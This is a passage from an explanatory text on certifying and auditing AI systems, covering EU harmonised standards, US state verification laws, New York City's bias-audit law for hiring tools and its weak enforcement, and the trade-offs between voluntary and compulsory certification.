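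The delay also means that, until the relevant harmonised standards or equivalent specifications exist, the biometric provider in the second row cannot assess itself and needs a notified body. The hiring-software vendor can assess itself with or without a standard, but without one it has to decide what "appropriate" means.

The presumption of conformity gives standards committees considerable power. A committee might decide, for example, whether hiring software can reject carers slightly more often than other suitable applicants, which is a political question as well as a technical one. Large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, but a carers' charity probably can't. Until recently, people often had to buy a standard to find out what it required. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest could require the Commission to give access to harmonised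 standards, because they have legal effects.

Compulsory outside assessment can also fail. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP had chosen and paid, missed the fraud involving PIP's breast implants.

### American states and Congress

In the United States, states have taken the lead. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The law applies to the companies best able to pay for audits and does not cover small vendors of hiring software. It also guarantees that outsiders will regularly examine a developer's work, which the September accord does not.

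Connecticut chose a more experimental approach, with a 2026 pilot for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state approves to check AI systems or their developers. Virginia's bill SB 384 takes up the same idea. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, contains a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

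A state that approves verifiers can address the weaknesses of a private market by refusing applicants with conflicts of interest and withdrawing approval from careless verifiers. But if verifiers compete for clients and the state rarely inspects their work, it may end up approving the most lenient ones. Officials would need enough expertise to tell a good verification from a bad one, and many people with that expertise can earn more in the industry.

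A legal benefit could persuade companies to get certified without forcing them. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications policy agency, suggests that certification could give companies some protection from liability, known as a "safe harbor". Suppose a vendor expects lawsuits over its hiring software to cost $200,000 a year. If a certificate would halve that, the vendor would save money as long as certification costs less than $100,000 a year.

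A wrongly granted certificate would weaken the court claim of a carer whom the software unfairly rejects, although she had no part in choosing the certifier. A rebuttable presumption in the vendor's favour would be safer than immunity, because the carer could still win with evidence that the software treated her unfairly or that the vendor had misled the assessor.

### New York City's bias audits

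New York City's Local Law 144 is the most direct test of compulsory audits for hiring tools. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers can use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They do not have to examine age, disability or career breaks, so they could miss a tool's bias against carers.

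Unlike the September accord, the city's rules define independence. They bar an auditor who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a material financial interest in either. But the rules do not require auditors to be accredited, and they set no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio has complied with this law, although it may still have broken others.

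For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required disclosures. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 373 employers whose reports are missing did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software may therefore decide that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is exempt or ignoring the law.

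An employer that commissions an audit and gets a bad result may also prefer not to publish it. Publishing the ratio would give rejected candidates and their lawyers evidence, whereas the city's penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. It had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. Operators on the city's information line misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls reporting a problem with such a tool.

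Complaints were unlikely to expose the problem, because candidates often do not know that software has assessed them. New York's experience shows that a mandate needs a register of the tools in use, a definition that employers cannot easily escape and inspectors who do not wait for complaints. With a register, the investigators could have told which of the 391 employers complied, which broke the law and which had no such tool. New York's experience does not show that compulsory audits fail when a regulator enforces them.

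### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary schemes can change quickly. If researchers find that hiring software gives carers lower scores, a private scheme can add a test at its next revision, while New York would have to amend its rules. Several schemes can also try different criteria before anyone imposes one on a whole market. NTIA cites LEED, a voluntary rating for environmentally friendly buildings, which gave lawmakers an objective standard for later building regulations.

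Vendors can choose not to apply for voluntary certification. This matters less if buyers care about the criteria, because they can refuse to buy uncertified products, but it matters much more when someone else bears the harm. In the earlier example of a market with two kinds of vendor, each sale of an untrustworthy system brought a gain of 10. If each such system also does 25 worth of harm to wrongly rejected candidates, its sale causes a net loss of 15. The employer and vendor are both content with the sale, so neither has a reason to ask for a certificate, but a law requiring one can stop the sale.

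The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for fairness in hiring than for the speed of the software, which employers can judge and will pay for. Security lies in between, because a leak also harms the customer. CDEI suggested a different division, with binding rules on safety and robustness and voluntary certificates for qualities such as fairness and explainability. An advantage of this division is that regulators know more about testing for safety. But the candidate's main protection, the fairness certificate, would then depend on the people with the least reason to pay for it.

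Compulsory certification is hardest on small firms. A vendor with 1,000 customers can recover the cost of a $60,000 assessment by charging each customer $60, while a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge each one $3,000. Public subsidies, shared test sets or simpler procedures for low-risk products would reduce the difference. An exemption based on size alone would not protect job applicants, because a three-person firm can sell software that screens a million CVs.

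Large firms can also gain from rules they help to write. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and leading AI companies produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private and that smaller developers objected. Developers cannot prepare for criteria they are not allowed to read, and buyers cannot judge what meeting those criteria is worth.

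Publishing the criteria is also necessary for legitimacy. NTIA notes that private certification of police technology has struggled to gain credibility because the communities most affected trust neither the police nor large technology companies. NTIA leaves open whether government or private bodies should lead certification. For hiring software, a public authority could make the value judgements, such as how large a gap between groups to tolerate. Private assessors could run the tests, with assessors assigned at random and their work rechecked, as in Gujarat.

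Weak criteria are more dangerous in a law than in a voluntary scheme, because every vendor will aim for them and no competing scheme can replace them. A legislature can limit the damage by stating the purpose in the law, leaving the measurements to rules that a regulator can revise, and setting a date for a public review. It can also require vendors to report the gap they measure even when they pass, so that after a few years the regulator would have the data to tell whether the limit was too lax.
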